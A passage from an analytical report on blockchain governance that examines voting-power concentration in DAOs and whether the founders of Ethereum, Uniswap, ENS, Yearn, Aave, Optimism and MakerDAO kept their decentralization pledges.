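*Systematizing DAO Governance* applied these measures to 54 DAOs in October 2026. Its authors started from all 7,864 organizations on Tally, a voting platform, and removed tests, duplicates and those whose tokens they could not match to market data. The median DAO looks much like the example, with fewer active votes:

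| Measure | Example | Median in *Systematizing DAO Governance* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest delegate | 40% | 41.6% |
| Share of the ten largest delegates | 80% | 97.8% |
| Delegates needed for a majority | 2 | 2 |
| Delegates needed for a quorum | 1 | 1 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Turnout, as a share of all tokens | 13% | 4.3% |

The largest delegate's share of the votes ranged from under 5% in one DAO to 100% in another. In 24 of the 38 DAOs with a reachable quorum, a single delegate could meet it alone. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass until holders delegated more. The founders of those 11 may have given up control without anyone else being able to use it.

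Only 25 of the 54 DAOs had finished a vote in the previous year, but inactivity does not explain the concentration. In 14 of the 23 active DAOs with a reachable quorum, one delegate could meet it alone.

A large delegate has not necessarily captured a DAO. A delegate with 40% of the votes may, like a member of parliament, represent thousands of people, in this case small holders who can take their votes back. The data can't show whether a delegate represents many holders or whether two delegate accounts belong to the same person. They also exclude votes held off the blockchain.

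Among 28 DAOs whose tokens were still trading, there was no sign that growth alone makes voting power more equal. DAOs with more valuable tokens had more holders, with a rank correlation of 0.61, but the correlation between token value and the concentration of votes was only −0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few DAOs, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

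*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) compares ownership with voting power. At Compound, 19 addresses hold more than half the tokens, while at ENS and Uniswap between one and eight addresses hold a third to a half. Delegation concentrates power further. The paper reports a Gini coefficient of 0.99 for voting power in all three projects, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. Any token with a great many tiny holders will have a high Gini coefficient, so the number of voters needed for a majority is more informative.

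Some delegates also vote more often than others, so actual decisions are a useful measure of control. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. Crypto exchanges also hold many tokens and could vote with them, although according to the paper they never have.

Unused votes can still become a threat. Halaburda (2025), in *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms*, describes how the entrepreneur Justin Sun used a large holding of tokens to take control of decisions at Steem, a social media platform built on a blockchain. In response, many users left to set up a copy called Hive.

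Founders may also concentrate power through the voting rules, without keeping many tokens themselves. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) studied 48 active DAOs on Ethereum and traced part of the concentration to three common mechanisms: registering tokens before voting, locking them up and delegating them. Designers introduced these mechanisms to improve security or participation, so using them does not prove bad faith.

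### Who can override the code

Voting studies miss people who can change or stop the software without a vote. *The Stages Framework* (2025), from L2BEAT, a research organization that tracks rollups, grades this power on those networks. Rollups process transactions cheaply outside Ethereum and post the results back to it. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's best-known founder, proposed the idea in 2022, and L2BEAT turned it into three stages in 2023.

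At Stage 0, a few people still fully control the network, but it must publish enough data and software for outsiders to reconstruct everyone's balances. It must also have a way to check the results it reports. If that check depends on outsiders challenging false results, at least five of them must be able to do so.

At Stage 1, the code normally controls the system, but a security council, a committee whose members hold emergency keys, can override it. At least 75% of the council, or nine of twelve members, must agree in order to block users' withdrawals indefinitely or push through false ones. Anyone else who wants to change the software must first give users at least seven days to withdraw.

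At Stage 2, anyone can challenge a false result, and the council may step in only for errors that the blockchain can detect. Users get at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted change, even if a DAO has approved it. Like Compound's timelock, this delay protects users from a few dominant voters.

The stages measure decentralization, not safety. L2BEAT points out that a team could easily launch a very unsafe network at Stage 2 by giving up control of software that nobody has tested properly. If each year there is a 5% chance of a serious bug that only the council could fix, and a 1% chance that the council abuses or loses its keys, users are safer with a council. If testing lowers the risk of such a bug to 0.1%, they are safer without one. Founders can therefore have a good reason to keep an override for a while. But they usually estimate the risks themselves, and anyone who wants to stay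 in control has a motive to exaggerate the risk of bugs.

Few networks have reached the upper stages. In August 2025 the newsletter Bankless reported that Buterin had praised six networks for making the changes needed to meet L2BEAT's updated rules for Stage 1. Only two of more than 50 major networks had reached Stage 2 by early 2026, according to the forum post *Only 2 Out of 50+ L2s Hit Stage 2 Decentralization*, which also quotes Buterin as saying that progress had been far slower than expected. In May 2026 the data site growthepie placed five of 25 networks in its "maturing" group and ten in its "early phase" group. These groups also reflect a network's age and readiness for use, so they do not correspond to L2BEAT's stages.

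A high grade also may not reflect who controls the money on a network. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)*, which proposes a rival measure, notes that many tokens used on rollups depend on outside companies or on the rollup itself. The right to withdraw to Ethereum protects people less if their token relies on another company's promise.

### When a pledge counts as kept

Judging whether founders kept a pledge requires knowing what they promised, which is often unclear. De Filippi and colleagues found that blockchain communities frequently commit to decentralizing without a public, workable definition of it. When a promise is vague, the fairest reading is what users would have understood it to mean at the time.

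Founders have kept a pledge if they have transferred the promised powers to the promised recipients, and the recipients can use them. The founders must also be unable, acting alone, to take the powers back or overrule how they are used. An emergency council does not break the pledge if its powers are narrow, the founders disclosed them, and the recipients can replace its members.

A pledge is reversed if the promised powers changed hands and later returned to the founders or to a small group they lead. This is true even if the new owners voted to return the powers and the vote was sensible and lawful, because the founders are back in charge.

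A pledge is kept only in form when the rules give the promised group the powers but the founders, or a few other people, still make the decisions. They can hold that control through votes, money, legal rights, technical dependence or informal influence. If the founders have transferred nothing, the pledge is unfulfilled, or broken if they promised a date and it has passed.

It usually takes a disagreement to tell a real handover from a superficial one. BlockchainGov warns that superficial handovers are hard to spot until something goes wrong and a small group pushes through a decision that the wider community opposes. The best evidence of a real handover is therefore that the founders opposed a decision, were overruled and then carried it out. Until that happens, any judgment that they kept their pledge is provisional.

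Compound is a useful test because anyone can buy its token, COMP, and vote, yet Halaburda reports that eight addresses control about half the voting power. Compound Labs promised to transfer the administrator's role to COMP holders, did so in 2020, and has not taken it back. It has provisionally kept that narrow promise, unless the founders and their investors control enough votes to decide alone.

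That possibility is hard to rule out because the company's shareholders, founders and team may have sold or delegated their COMP since 2020, and an address does not reveal its owner. The problem is common. Whale Alert's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* (2026) reports that a European Central Bank staff paper on four other DAOs could not publicly identify roughly a third of the top voters in its data from 2022 and 2023.

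If Compound Labs had promised control to its users at large, it would matter much less who owns the eight addresses that hold half the voting power. At anything near the usual turnout, those addresses can outvote everyone else, so Compound Labs would have kept its promise only formally. Half of the DAOs in *Systematizing DAO Governance* would also fail to meet that broader promise, because two or fewer delegates hold a majority of the votes in each.

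## Giving up control for good: Ethereum, Uniswap, ENS and Yearn

When Compound Labs gave up its admin key, the power to rewrite Compound's contracts passed to the token holders, who still have it. Founders can go further and publish contracts that nobody can change, which leaves no such power for anyone to buy, steal or win in a vote.

Removing a power is a stronger commitment than promising not to use it. A founder may sincerely promise to use an emergency key only for repairs, but users also have to trust whoever holds the key next, and a court could order either of them to use it. Destroying the key ends those risks, but it doesn't protect users from any other power the founder kept.

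The founders of Ethereum, Uniswap, the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) and Yearn Finance all gave up control that they could not take back on their own. Uniswap's founders came closest to removing a power outright. Ethereum's founders spread control among many people, and the founders of ENS and Yearn gave it to token holders.

### Ethereum and the 2016 fork

Ethereum's founders advertised it as a place for applications that run "exactly as programmed", free from censorship and outside interference. For that to be true, even the founders had to be unable to interfere. They set no date for a handover. The network started in 2015 under the founders and the nonprofit Ethereum Foundation, and control spread gradually afterward, as Variant describes. Several independent teams now write the clients, the programs that the network's computers run. Hundreds of thousands of validators, which are accounts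 with a deposit in ether, check and confirm transactions.

Changing Ethereum's rules therefore requires many people to cooperate. There is no binding vote. Developers publish a proposal, the client teams write it into their programs, and the people who run the computers decide whether to install the new version. If only some of them do, the network can split into two blockchains with a shared history. Vitalik Buterin can propose a change, and many people will listen, but neither he nor the foundation has an admin key that would let them put it into effect.

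In 2016, this kind of cooperation reversed the results of code that was supposed to be final. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as smart contracts on Ethereum, and its creators told investors that the code set the terms. It raised about 14% of all ether. On June 17, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond.

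Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the client software that moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract that let investors withdraw it. Nothing in The DAO's code provided for this. Most of the network switched to the new version on July 20. Opponents kept running the old version, and their blockchain, where the attacker kept the stolen ether, survives as Ethereum Classic.

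Enough people acting together can thus override an unchangeable contract by changing the blockchain it runs on. This applies to every contract on Ethereum, including Uniswap's. But such a change is hard to make, since most of the network must agree to it in public, and those who object can keep using the old version.

It is harder to say how far the founders controlled the outcome. They could not make anyone install the new software. But Buterin and several other leading developers had been curators of The DAO, responsible for vetting its proposals. The team behind Geth, the most widely used client, made the fork its default setting after an informal poll in which holders of only a small share of all ether took part. Hofman, DuPont and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain Governance*, observe that communities have resolved such crises through social negotiation or by splitting, rather than through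 code. They cite DuPont's earlier finding that when The DAO broke down, people used their existing ties to negotiate and influence one another. That kind of negotiation favors well-connected people, and the founders were among the best connected in Ethereum.

A later case is better evidence that control had spread. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled shared wallet code written by the company Parity, which left more than 500,000 ether out of reach. Parity made one of the two main Ethereum clients, and its founder, Gavin Wood, had co-founded Ethereum. Influential insiders wanted the money restored, but a 2018 proposal to do so failed to win enough support. The loss was only about half a percent of all ether, so refusing was easier than it would have been in 2016, and the case doesn't prove that the community would accept a loss as large as The DAO's.

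Staking, the deposit system Ethereum adopted in 2022, has raised a different worry because validators' votes count in proportion to the ether they have deposited. Validators with more than a third of all deposits can stop the network from finalizing transactions, and those with two thirds can choose which valid version of recent history to finalize. One operator can run thousands of validators, so counting validators overstates how many people are in charge. Lido, the largest staking service, held almost a third of all deposits in 2023, a year after its token holders voted against limiting its growth.

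Variant presents Ethereum as a staged handover that worked, but acknowledges the risk from large staking providers and notes that the community openly tracks it. Variant invests in crypto, so it has an interest in having a success to point to. These providers cannot rewrite the rules, because other computers on the network would reject blocks that break them. But they could delay or exclude other people's transactions, the kind of interference that Ethereum's founders said would be impossible.

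The foundation's influence rests on money and reputation, which no software change can remove, but it has been reducing its own role. On June 23, 2026, it announced that it would cut its staff by 20% and narrow its goals, according to *ENS Proposal Signals Retreat from DAO Governance Model* (Castro, 2026). Buterin had written in May that the foundation was "not designed to be an eternal steward" and should become one of many organizations supporting Ethereum. The day before the cuts, some former foundation researchers launched an independent laboratory, Ethlabs, backed by the companies Bitmine and Sharplink and the Ethereum co-founder Joe Lubin.

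Buterin argues that several organizations with narrow missions are harder to capture than a single foundation with a broad one. That is plausible if they have different funders with different interests. But companies that hold ether as an investment may want research that raises its price, so Ethereum could come to depend less on the foundation and more on large investors. The foundation's restraint is also only a policy, which a later board could reverse by hiring people again.

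### Uniswap's unchangeable contracts

On Uniswap, people called liquidity providers deposit pairs of tokens in a shared pool, and a formula in the contract sets the price at which others can trade with the pool. Traders pay a fee, which for years went entirely to the providers. In September 2020, the founding company, Uniswap Labs, issued a governance token called UNI and promised that the community would own and guide the exchange. The Block's *Decentralized exchange Uniswap goes live with a governance token, dubbed UNI* (2020) reports that the company also pledged to protect Uniswap's "indestructible and autonomous" qualities.

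Uniswap's code supports the second promise. Aragon's *UNI*, a report on the rights of token holders, finds that nobody can alter the core contracts of versions 2, 3 and 4, and that they have no function to pause trading or freeze funds. Neither Uniswap Labs nor the token holders, even voting unanimously, could confiscate a user's deposit.

Nobody can edit an existing version of Uniswap, so Uniswap Labs improves the exchange by publishing a new version alongside the old one. Users who dislike the new version can keep using the old one, whereas Compound's users have to leave before an unwanted change takes effect.

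Token holders do have some powers over Uniswap. They can divert part of the trading fees, spend the treasury and change the voting contract. They can also create new UNI, but only up to 2% of the total supply per year, a limit that nobody can raise. Uniswap's *UNI Token* reports that they have never created any. Holders can therefore be sure that inflation will not exceed 2% a year, but they have only the voters' record to suggest that it will stay at zero.

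#### Who received the tokens

Uniswap Labs announced in 2020 that 60% of the tokens would go to the community. The Block reported the rest as 21.51% for the team and future employees, 17.80% for investors and 0.069% for advisors, so the total is slightly under 100%. Uniswap now lists these shares as 21.27%, 18.04% and 0.69%, which brings the total to 100%. In both versions, the team, investors and advisors received about 40%, more than the "one third" given in the main part of BlockchainGov's handbook.

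The community's 60% is also less than it seems, because 43% of all tokens went into a treasury that the voters control. Past users could claim 15% immediately, and another 2% went to people who supplied tokens for trading that autumn. Outside the treasury, insiders had 40 of every 57 tokens, or about 70%.

Those tokens were meant to become available to insiders over four years, which would have given other holders time to organize. But *The UNI Token*, by the data firm Glassnode, reported that the team's and investors' tokens apparently weren't locked, and that this amounted to administrator's rights over the protocol. Glassnode did not know who held the keys and thought there was probably a defensible explanation, such as an emergency override. The complaint applies only to the powers that token votes control, since even insiders with every token could not have changed the exchange contracts.

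#### The 2025 vote on fees

For five years, token holders had the power to take a share of the trading fees and didn't use it. In late 2025, Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, and two leaders of the Uniswap Foundation proposed that they start. Under Adams, Ng and Walsh's *UNIfication Proposal* (2025), liquidity providers would get $25 of the $30 fee on a $10,000 trade in version 2, instead of all of it, and the other $5 would go to a contract. Anyone can claim the contract's contents by destroying a set amount of UNI, which makes the remaining tokens scarcer. The holders also agreed to destroy 100 million UNI from the treasury, roughly the amount that would have been destroyed if they had taken a share of the fees from the start.

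The proposal passed on December 25 by 125,342,017 votes to 742, ForkLog reported. Uniswap had generated more than $1 billion in fees over the previous year, according to The Defiant. If token holders took a sixth of that across the whole exchange, they would divert more than $160 million a year from liquidity providers, although the fee began on only some of the pools. The voters' power over fees is evidently valuable, but the code keeps it narrow. In version 2, they can only switch a fixed fee on or off for all pools at once.

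The same vote gave Uniswap Labs a larger role. In 2022, token holders had approved creating the Uniswap Foundation, which Blockworks' *Uniswap Community Votes to Create First-time Foundation* described as an independent entity. Most of its employees now moved to Uniswap Labs, which took over the foundation's work on grants, governance and developer support. Adams and Callil Capuozzo joined the three directors on the foundation's board. Uniswap Labs also gets an annual budget of 20 million UNI, and in return it agreed to stop charging fees on its own website, wallet and programming interface.

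The company also promised not to pursue strategies that conflict with token holders' interests. According to The Block (2025), the promise is part of a services agreement that is legally binding in Wyoming, where the holders have organized as a nonprofit association called DUNI. Two people appointed by the foundation negotiated for the holders, and one of them, Hart Lambur, sat on the foundation's board. The foundation had co-written the proposal, so the holders' negotiators were not fully independent of the people asking for the deal.

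Voters can also cut off Uniswap Labs' funding. The company receives its budget in quarterly payments, and token holders can cancel any that have not yet been made, according to the text of the executed vote, again by Adams and colleagues. Cancelling payments is quicker than suing over whether a strategy conflicted with their interests. But the company still owns the Uniswap trademarks. Aragon notes that DUNI may use the name only while the agreement lasts, so voters who dismissed Uniswap Labs could lose the right to use the exchange's name.

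The lopsided result doesn't show that the wider community led the decision. The votes in favor equaled about an eighth of the original supply, and the count doesn't show how many belonged to founders or investors. One forum commenter complained that the proposal read more like an announcement than a discussion. Another pointed out that Uniswap Labs has shareholders who expect their shares to rise, and that it has to sell its UNI to profit from the new arrangement, which would reduce its stake in the exchange.

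Uniswap's founders have kept their promise that nobody could take over the exchange contracts, in a way that doesn't depend on their goodwill. The promise of community leadership is less secure because it depends on who owns the tokens and on a company that employs the developers, owns the name and now does most of the foundation's work.

### ENS and the founder with half the votes

ENS lets people register readable names, such as alice.eth, in place of the long strings of characters that identify Ethereum accounts. In November 2021, four years after ENS launched, the team created a DAO to control it and a Cayman Islands foundation to represent the DAO legally. Half of the token supply went into the DAO's treasury, 25% to users, and about 19% to core contributors.

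According to BlockchainGov, people claiming ENS tokens had to choose a delegate and vote on the articles of a constitution. The first article bars the DAO from infringing people's ownership of their names. Changing the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, with at least 1% of all tokens voting. The founders could no longer change the DAO-controlled contracts or spend the DAO's treasury without a vote. They could still take part in votes, and their company, ENS Labs, continued to develop the software.

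The treasury soon became a danger to ENS. Few holders voted, so an attacker could buy enough tokens to win a vote and transfer the treasury to himself. ENS estimates in its documentation that such an attack could have returned up to three times its cost in December 2023. As a stopgap, ENS delegated 3.8 million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals. It then set up a security council of eight people, who can cancel a harmful proposal after it has passed but cannot make or amend one.

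According to ENS, after two years anyone could call a function that permanently switched off the council's power. An emergency power that ends by default is a stronger commitment than a promise to give it up someday, because its holders have to win a vote to keep it. At ENS, however, this arrangement gave a founder a great deal of influence over who would hold the power next.

The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council Weeks After Founder Blocked Renewal* (2026) estimates that ENS co-founder Nick Johnson controlled about 3.26 million votes in the summer of 2026. That was about 3% of all ENS tokens but half of all delegated tokens. A proposal to renew the Security Council failed with 1.14 million votes in favor and 3.86 million against, according to Tally (2026). Without Johnson's votes, it would have passed by almost two to one. Johnson said he supported renewing the council,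 but not with those members.

Token holders approved a new council on July 20, four days before the old one's power was due to expire. Johnson wrote the proposal and sits on the eight-member council with his co-founder, Alex Van de Sande. Another member, Alex Netto, has strongly criticized the concentration of power at ENS. The new council needs five votes to cancel a proposal, up from four, so the two founders can't cancel one alone or stop the other six from cancelling one. A new procedure allows members who exceed their mandate to be removed.

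In June, Katherine Wu, the chief operating officer of ENS Labs, had already proposed a larger change, which would give the foundation much of the DAO's treasury and authority over strategy. She argued that token voting worked well for looking after the protocol but was "structurally incredibly bad" for running an organization. ENS needs to negotiate with internet standards bodies, for example, and somebody needs the authority to sign agreements. The foundation would have a full-time director and a board of five, with two members from ENS Labs and three chosen with its input, Castro reports.

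Material funding decisions would need votes from four of the five directors, so any two directors could block one. The Defiant described this as a veto for the three independent directors, but the two from ENS Labs could use it too. The foundation would not be allowed to vote with tokens it held.

Token holders approved a narrower version in August. The foundation gained administrative control of an endowment of about $65 million, according to The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026). The DAO kept an operating fund of about $16 million, which the June draft would also have moved, according to Tally. It also kept control of the protocol and about 54.6 million ENS tokens, apart from a single transfer of 1 million to pay the foundation's staff, according to ENS DAO (2026).

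The new structure may formally keep token holders in control of both the protocol and the foundation, as ENS (2026) maintains, but winning a vote against Johnson's wishes would take nearly all the other active delegates, or many holders who do not usually take part. If other people delegated some of his votes to him, they can take them back, so his position would be less secure than if he owned all the tokens behind his votes. Still, as of 2026, the founders of ENS have kept their pledge mainly in form, and they have regained some control over money through the foundation.

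### Yearn after its founder left

Andre Cronje gave up more ownership than the other founders. When he launched Yearn's token, YFI, in July 2020, he reserved none for himself. Users earned all 30,000 tokens by depositing money. He also transferred the power to create more to nine people, six of whom had to agree. According to BlockchainGov, he wanted Yearn to be credibly decentralized, and the token attracted users at a time when many similar projects were launching their own.

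Cronje had no reserved block of votes to decide Yearn's future. The holders soon voted to stop issuing tokens at 30,000, which made their own scarcer. But buyers couldn't depend on that limit, because the holders could still vote to issue more. In early 2021 the holders created another 6,666 tokens to pay contributors and fund development.

Yearn's token plunged in March 2022 when Cronje announced his exit, although he was already inactive there. BlockchainGov treats the plunge as a sign of his lasting informal influence. It does show that traders still associated Yearn with him, and a founder whose departure can do so much damage has some leverage, since people may give way to keep him. But it does not show that he could decide what Yearn did. Some traders may not have realized how little he was involved.

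Because Cronje had no reserved stake, he could not dominate votes, but he also had less to lose by leaving. Founders who hold many tokens lose money if the project fails, which gives them a reason to stay. Yearn continued without him, and in late 2025, more than three years after he left, the holders reorganized its teams into units that have to earn revenue to justify their budgets. The community's ability to make that change is better evidence of a real handover than the distribution of tokens in 2020.

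### When the software needs repair

Cronje warned Yearn's first users that he was testing the software while they used it and that it probably had bugs. Attackers have since hacked the project many times. If he had made every part of it unchangeable at the start, users would have been protected from a dishonest administrator, but nobody could have fixed the flaws that attackers found.

Uniswap's users accept some of this risk. If someone found a serious flaw in version 3, Uniswap Labs could publish a corrected version and tell people to withdraw their money. It could not pause the contracts first, and the public warning would also alert thieves. The risk is bearable partly because the unchangeable contracts do a fairly limited job and developers and attackers have had years to examine the older versions.

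Publishing the code does not ensure that anyone has checked it. Hofman and colleagues point out that relatively few people review even open-source code, and that skilled developers may be able to hide what they have done in it. If the code contains a hidden flaw when the admin key is removed, nobody can use the key to fix it.

Founders can limit the downside of giving up control by keeping the power to stop actions but not the power to start them. The ENS council can cancel a malicious proposal but cannot spend the treasury, so a thief would gain less by bribing its members than by bribing the holders of an ordinary admin key. The council could still do harm by blocking legitimate decisions, and its veto would not help if the flaw were in an unchangeable contract that was already paying out money.

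Irreversible code can also harm people who never chose to rely on it. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where digital currency comes from, runs on Ethereum contracts that its developers made unchangeable in 2020. When the United States imposed sanctions on it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money, the developers could not shut down those contracts. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not block the contracts as property, because nobody could own or control them. Even a government could not undo the developers' commitment, so criminals could keep using the service.

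## Keeping control or taking it back: Aave, Optimism, MakerDAO, Arbitrum and Libra

Tornado Cash's developers could not stop their own software even when a government wanted them to. The founders of Aave, Optimism, MakerDAO, Arbitrum and Libra kept more power to change course, and all of them used it. Aave's founding company earned money from a website it had never handed over. Optimism's founders took back control of strategy and spending in one of their regular revisions of the rules, and MakerDAO's founder returned with a plan that token holders approved. Arbitrum's foundation started spending its budget before voters had decided on it. The companies behind Libra removed their decentralization promise from the next version of the plan.

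### Aave and the website its founders kept

Aave is a lending service similar to Compound. Stani Kulechov founded it in 2017 as ETHLend, raised $16 million by selling tokens, and promised in the project's first white paper that a DAO would eventually govern it. In 2020 his company, Aave Labs, gave token holders control of the lending contracts and all the fees those contracts earn, and token holders still have both. The company kept aave.com, the website most people use to reach the contracts.

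Borrowers can use the website to swap one currency for another, for example to change their collateral. From 2022 these swaps went through a service called ParaSwap, which sent some money to the DAO's treasury. In 2025 Aave Labs moved them to a competitor, CoW Swap, and added a fee of 0.15% to 0.25%. In the forum thread *Aave Cowswap Integration* (December 2025), a delegate known as EzR3aL reported test trades showing that the fee went to an address outside the DAO's treasury. One weekly payment on Ethereum was about 46 ether, then worth some $152,000. EzR3aL assumed $200,000 a week across all networks, or more than $10 million a year.

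That estimate measures what Aave Labs gained. The DAO lost less, because ParaSwap had paid it only the surplus when a trade got a better price than the one quoted. Aave Labs put that surplus at $200,000 to $250,000 a quarter, or at most $1 million a year, so most of the $10 million was a new charge on users. The Aave Chan Initiative (ACI), which the DAO paid to help run its governance, replied that the DAO had also lost fees on flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. ParaSwap had used Aave's flash loans, but many of the traders who filled CoW Swap's orders used free ones from competing services.

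Aave Labs replied that the DAO governs the lending contracts, while the website is a private product that the company builds, secures and pays for. It called the ParaSwap money a donation that nobody was entitled to, and said CoW Swap protected users from traders who profit by seeing their orders in advance. Anyone could build another website on the same contracts. Kulechov added that a DAO should not subsidize one company's application because others would then struggle to compete, and he criticized Uniswap's new arrangement with its founding company for that reason. Aave Labs conceded that it should have announced the change more clearly. It later wrote in the same thread that it did not consider decentralized decisions about products "to be viable or scalable".

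This defense is stronger for the software than for the web address where people find it. The DAO had paid for a redesign of the Aave brand, and its lending record was a large part of why people trusted the name. But a private company appears to own the trademark, so a competing website run by the DAO might not be able to call itself Aave. ACI's engineers had also made dozens of improvements to the company's website because they believed its income would go to the DAO. ACI called this a "tacit relationship", but its case was weaker because no one had written down who owned the website's revenue.

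Aave Labs therefore kept its explicit pledge, since it never took back the lending contracts or their fees. But token holders had reasonably expected more. The company got around this expectation by keeping an asset that the pledge did not mention and that became valuable because of the assets it had given away.

#### The vote on the brand

On December 16, 2025, Ernesto Boado tried to close that route. He had worked at Aave Labs and then co-founded BGD Labs, which maintained much of Aave's code for the DAO. Boado (2025), in *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, asked token holders to request control of the Aave name, domains and social media accounts through a legal entity that answered to the DAO. (An ARFC, or Aave Request for Final Comments, is a late stage in the DAO's procedure.) He accepted that Aave Labs might own the software on the website, but argued that this did not entitle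 it to the domain. His request also covered assets his own company held, and he thought anyone with a direct conflict of interest should abstain.

Five days later, Aave Labs put the proposal to a vote without consulting him, according to DL News' *Aave Labs critics lose key DAO vote*. Kulechov said there had been enough discussion. Critics saw the vote as an attempt to settle the matter while many members were away for Christmas. Boado called it "disgraceful" and urged people to abstain in protest. When voting ended on Christmas Day, 55% of votes were against the proposal, 41% were abstentions and 3.5% were in favor.

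Because of the protest, the 3.5% is a poor measure of how many holders wanted the DAO to own the brand. Yet the proposal would have lost even if every abstention had been a vote in favor. The result is less meaningful because it is unclear who cast the 55% against. Critics suspected Aave Labs of organizing friendly token holders, and the rules did not prevent the company from voting on whether to give up its own property.

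Even a yes vote would not have transferred the assets. Token holders can change Aave's contracts because the software carries out their decisions, but a domain or trademark changes hands only when its owner signs it over or a court orders it. Under Boado's proposal, token holders could only ask the owners to hand over the assets, and seek legal advice if the owners refused.

#### The departures and the deal

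BGD Labs announced in *BGD. Leaving Aave* that it would stop work when its contract ended on April 1, 2026. According to Bankless, BGD objected that Aave Labs had absolute control over the brand and immense influence over votes, and that it was hostile to version 3 of the lending contracts, which it wanted to replace with a version 4 it had developed alone. Chaos Labs, which managed Aave's financial risks, and ACI also left.

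Leaving strengthened the company that those who left were protesting against, though it is often the best protection for people who lose a vote. The DAO still needed somebody to maintain the code and run its procedures, and Aave Labs was the obvious candidate. In Aave Labs' *[ARFC] Aave Will Win Framework*, the company offered to take over most of the work of BGD Labs and ACI. It would also send the DAO all revenue from Aave-branded products, including the swap fees, and work only on Aave. In return it asked for $25 million for one year and 75,000 AAVE tokens released over four years.

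The offer passed a preliminary vote with 52.58% in favor and 42% against, according to The Block's *'Aave will win' proposal clears temp check with 52.6% backing*. Aave Labs then moved the version 4 launch and brand ownership into separate votes. The final version passed in April with about 75% in favor, according to yyctrader in *Aave DAO Votes to Consolidate All Revenue Under AAVE Token*.

The token holders thus recovered the swap fees, but the DAO agreed to pay Aave Labs more in cash than those fees were bringing in, which the company estimated at $12 million to $24 million a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aave Labs, because its budget also covers new applications and the duties of two firms that had together cost about $9 million a year. The terms on revenue are fairly strict. The company may deduct payments to partners and incentives for users but none of its own running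 costs, and an independent party must check the figures each quarter.

It returns any money it does not spend, and it will need another vote for its next budget. That gives the DAO some leverage, but the DAO can credibly threaten to refuse the money only if somebody else could do the work. Several independent firms could have done it before the dispute, but three of them have since left.

Aave Labs had also promised to present a plan for the brand within 180 days. In October 2026 it was proposing a Cayman Islands foundation, according to *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property* (Jones, 2026), an article its publisher marks as generated without human review. The foundation would have no members and would not control the lending contracts. Creating it would not transfer the trademark, domains or code, each of which would need its own vote. Until those transfers happen,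 the company can use the same way out again.

The dispute's effect on Aave's business is hard to isolate. The AAVE token fell 22% in the weeks before the Christmas vote. Money in the lending contracts dropped from nearly $45 billion in October 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, but Fortune attributes the drop to a general downturn and to a hack of other projects to which Aave was exposed.

### Optimism's return to its founding company

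Aave Labs and its critics disagreed about what the company had promised. Optimism's founders avoided that kind of argument by saying the rules would keep changing.

The Optimism Foundation launched a token in April 2022, shortly after the founding company, OP Labs, raised $150 million. It set up two voting bodies: the Token House, where votes depend on how many tokens people hold, and the Citizens' House, where each member has one vote. The Citizens' House was a safeguard against rule by the largest holders, who were likely to include insiders because the plan reserved 19% of the tokens for core contributors and 17% for investors. Between them, the houses could vote on software upgrades, on creating new tokens and on removing the director of the foundation, which controls the main treasury.

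Optimism revised this system every "season", a working period of several months. Few projects examined their own distribution of power as closely as Optimism, which published milestones for handing over further powers and commissioned researchers to design an index of how concentrated power was.

For Season 9, Optimism announced that members of its two houses would no longer propose initiatives or allocate funding as before. OP Labs would run strategy and operations, and the community would focus on holding it to account, somewhat as shareholders do at a public company.

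The founders cited competition. Many networks now offer cheap transactions on top of Ethereum, and a company can change its plans faster than two assemblies can. Optimism had spent years promoting a "Superchain", a group of networks that would use its software and share its governance, and then dropped the strategy. Each such change meant persuading token holders, citizens and partner networks to go along with it. Walden's playbook had advised founders to find a successful product before sharing control, and by that standard Optimism had shared control over its strategy too early.

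Because the founders had presented the arrangement as an experiment, they could withdraw powers at the start of a new season without violating any specific commitment. Learning from experience requires some of this flexibility, but a founder can also use it to take back whatever has become inconvenient. A rule that certain powers could only grow from one season to the next would have allowed experiments while ruling out this reversal.

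An earlier retreat by Optimism was easier to justify. In June 2024 it began to let anyone challenge false results on its network, a protection users had long awaited. Reviewers found flaws in the new system, and in August the network went back to one that relied on approved participants. It restored open challenges in September, after developers had fixed the flaws. Users lost some protection for a few weeks, but they knew why and what had to be fixed first. In Season 9, control of strategy and spending returned to OP Labs with no comparable condition for giving it back.

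Optimism has therefore reversed part of its pledge. The community still votes on upgrades and on the foundation's director, which are substantial formal powers. It will become clearer whether they provide real accountability if the houses ever reject an upgrade that OP Labs wants or dismiss a director.

### MakerDAO and the founder who came back

MakerDAO's founders gave up much more, including the organization they had worked through. MakerDAO's currency, DAI, is meant to stay worth one dollar. People create DAI by locking up other assets as collateral, and holders of the MKR token vote on which assets to accept and on what terms. The companies behind other digital dollars can freeze their customers' money, so MakerDAO had a strong commercial reason to show that DAI had no such company behind it.

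In 2021 the Maker Foundation returned 84,000 MKR from its development fund to the DAO and announced that it would dissolve. A separate foundation held the brand. Teams called Core Units, which the token holders paid and could dismiss, did the daily work. The main founder, Rune Christensen, largely withdrew but kept a large personal holding of MKR and his standing in the community.

In 2022 Christensen returned with a restructuring he called the Endgame Plan. He argued that MakerDAO had become too complicated for its own voters, who had disengaged because they felt their votes made no difference, and that the Core Units were spending too much of its revenue. The plan reduced the central organization to a few essential functions and moved other work to smaller, semi-independent DAOs. After the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash that August, Christensen also wanted DAI to rely less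 on collateral that governments could seize, even if DAI eventually had to give up its link to the dollar.

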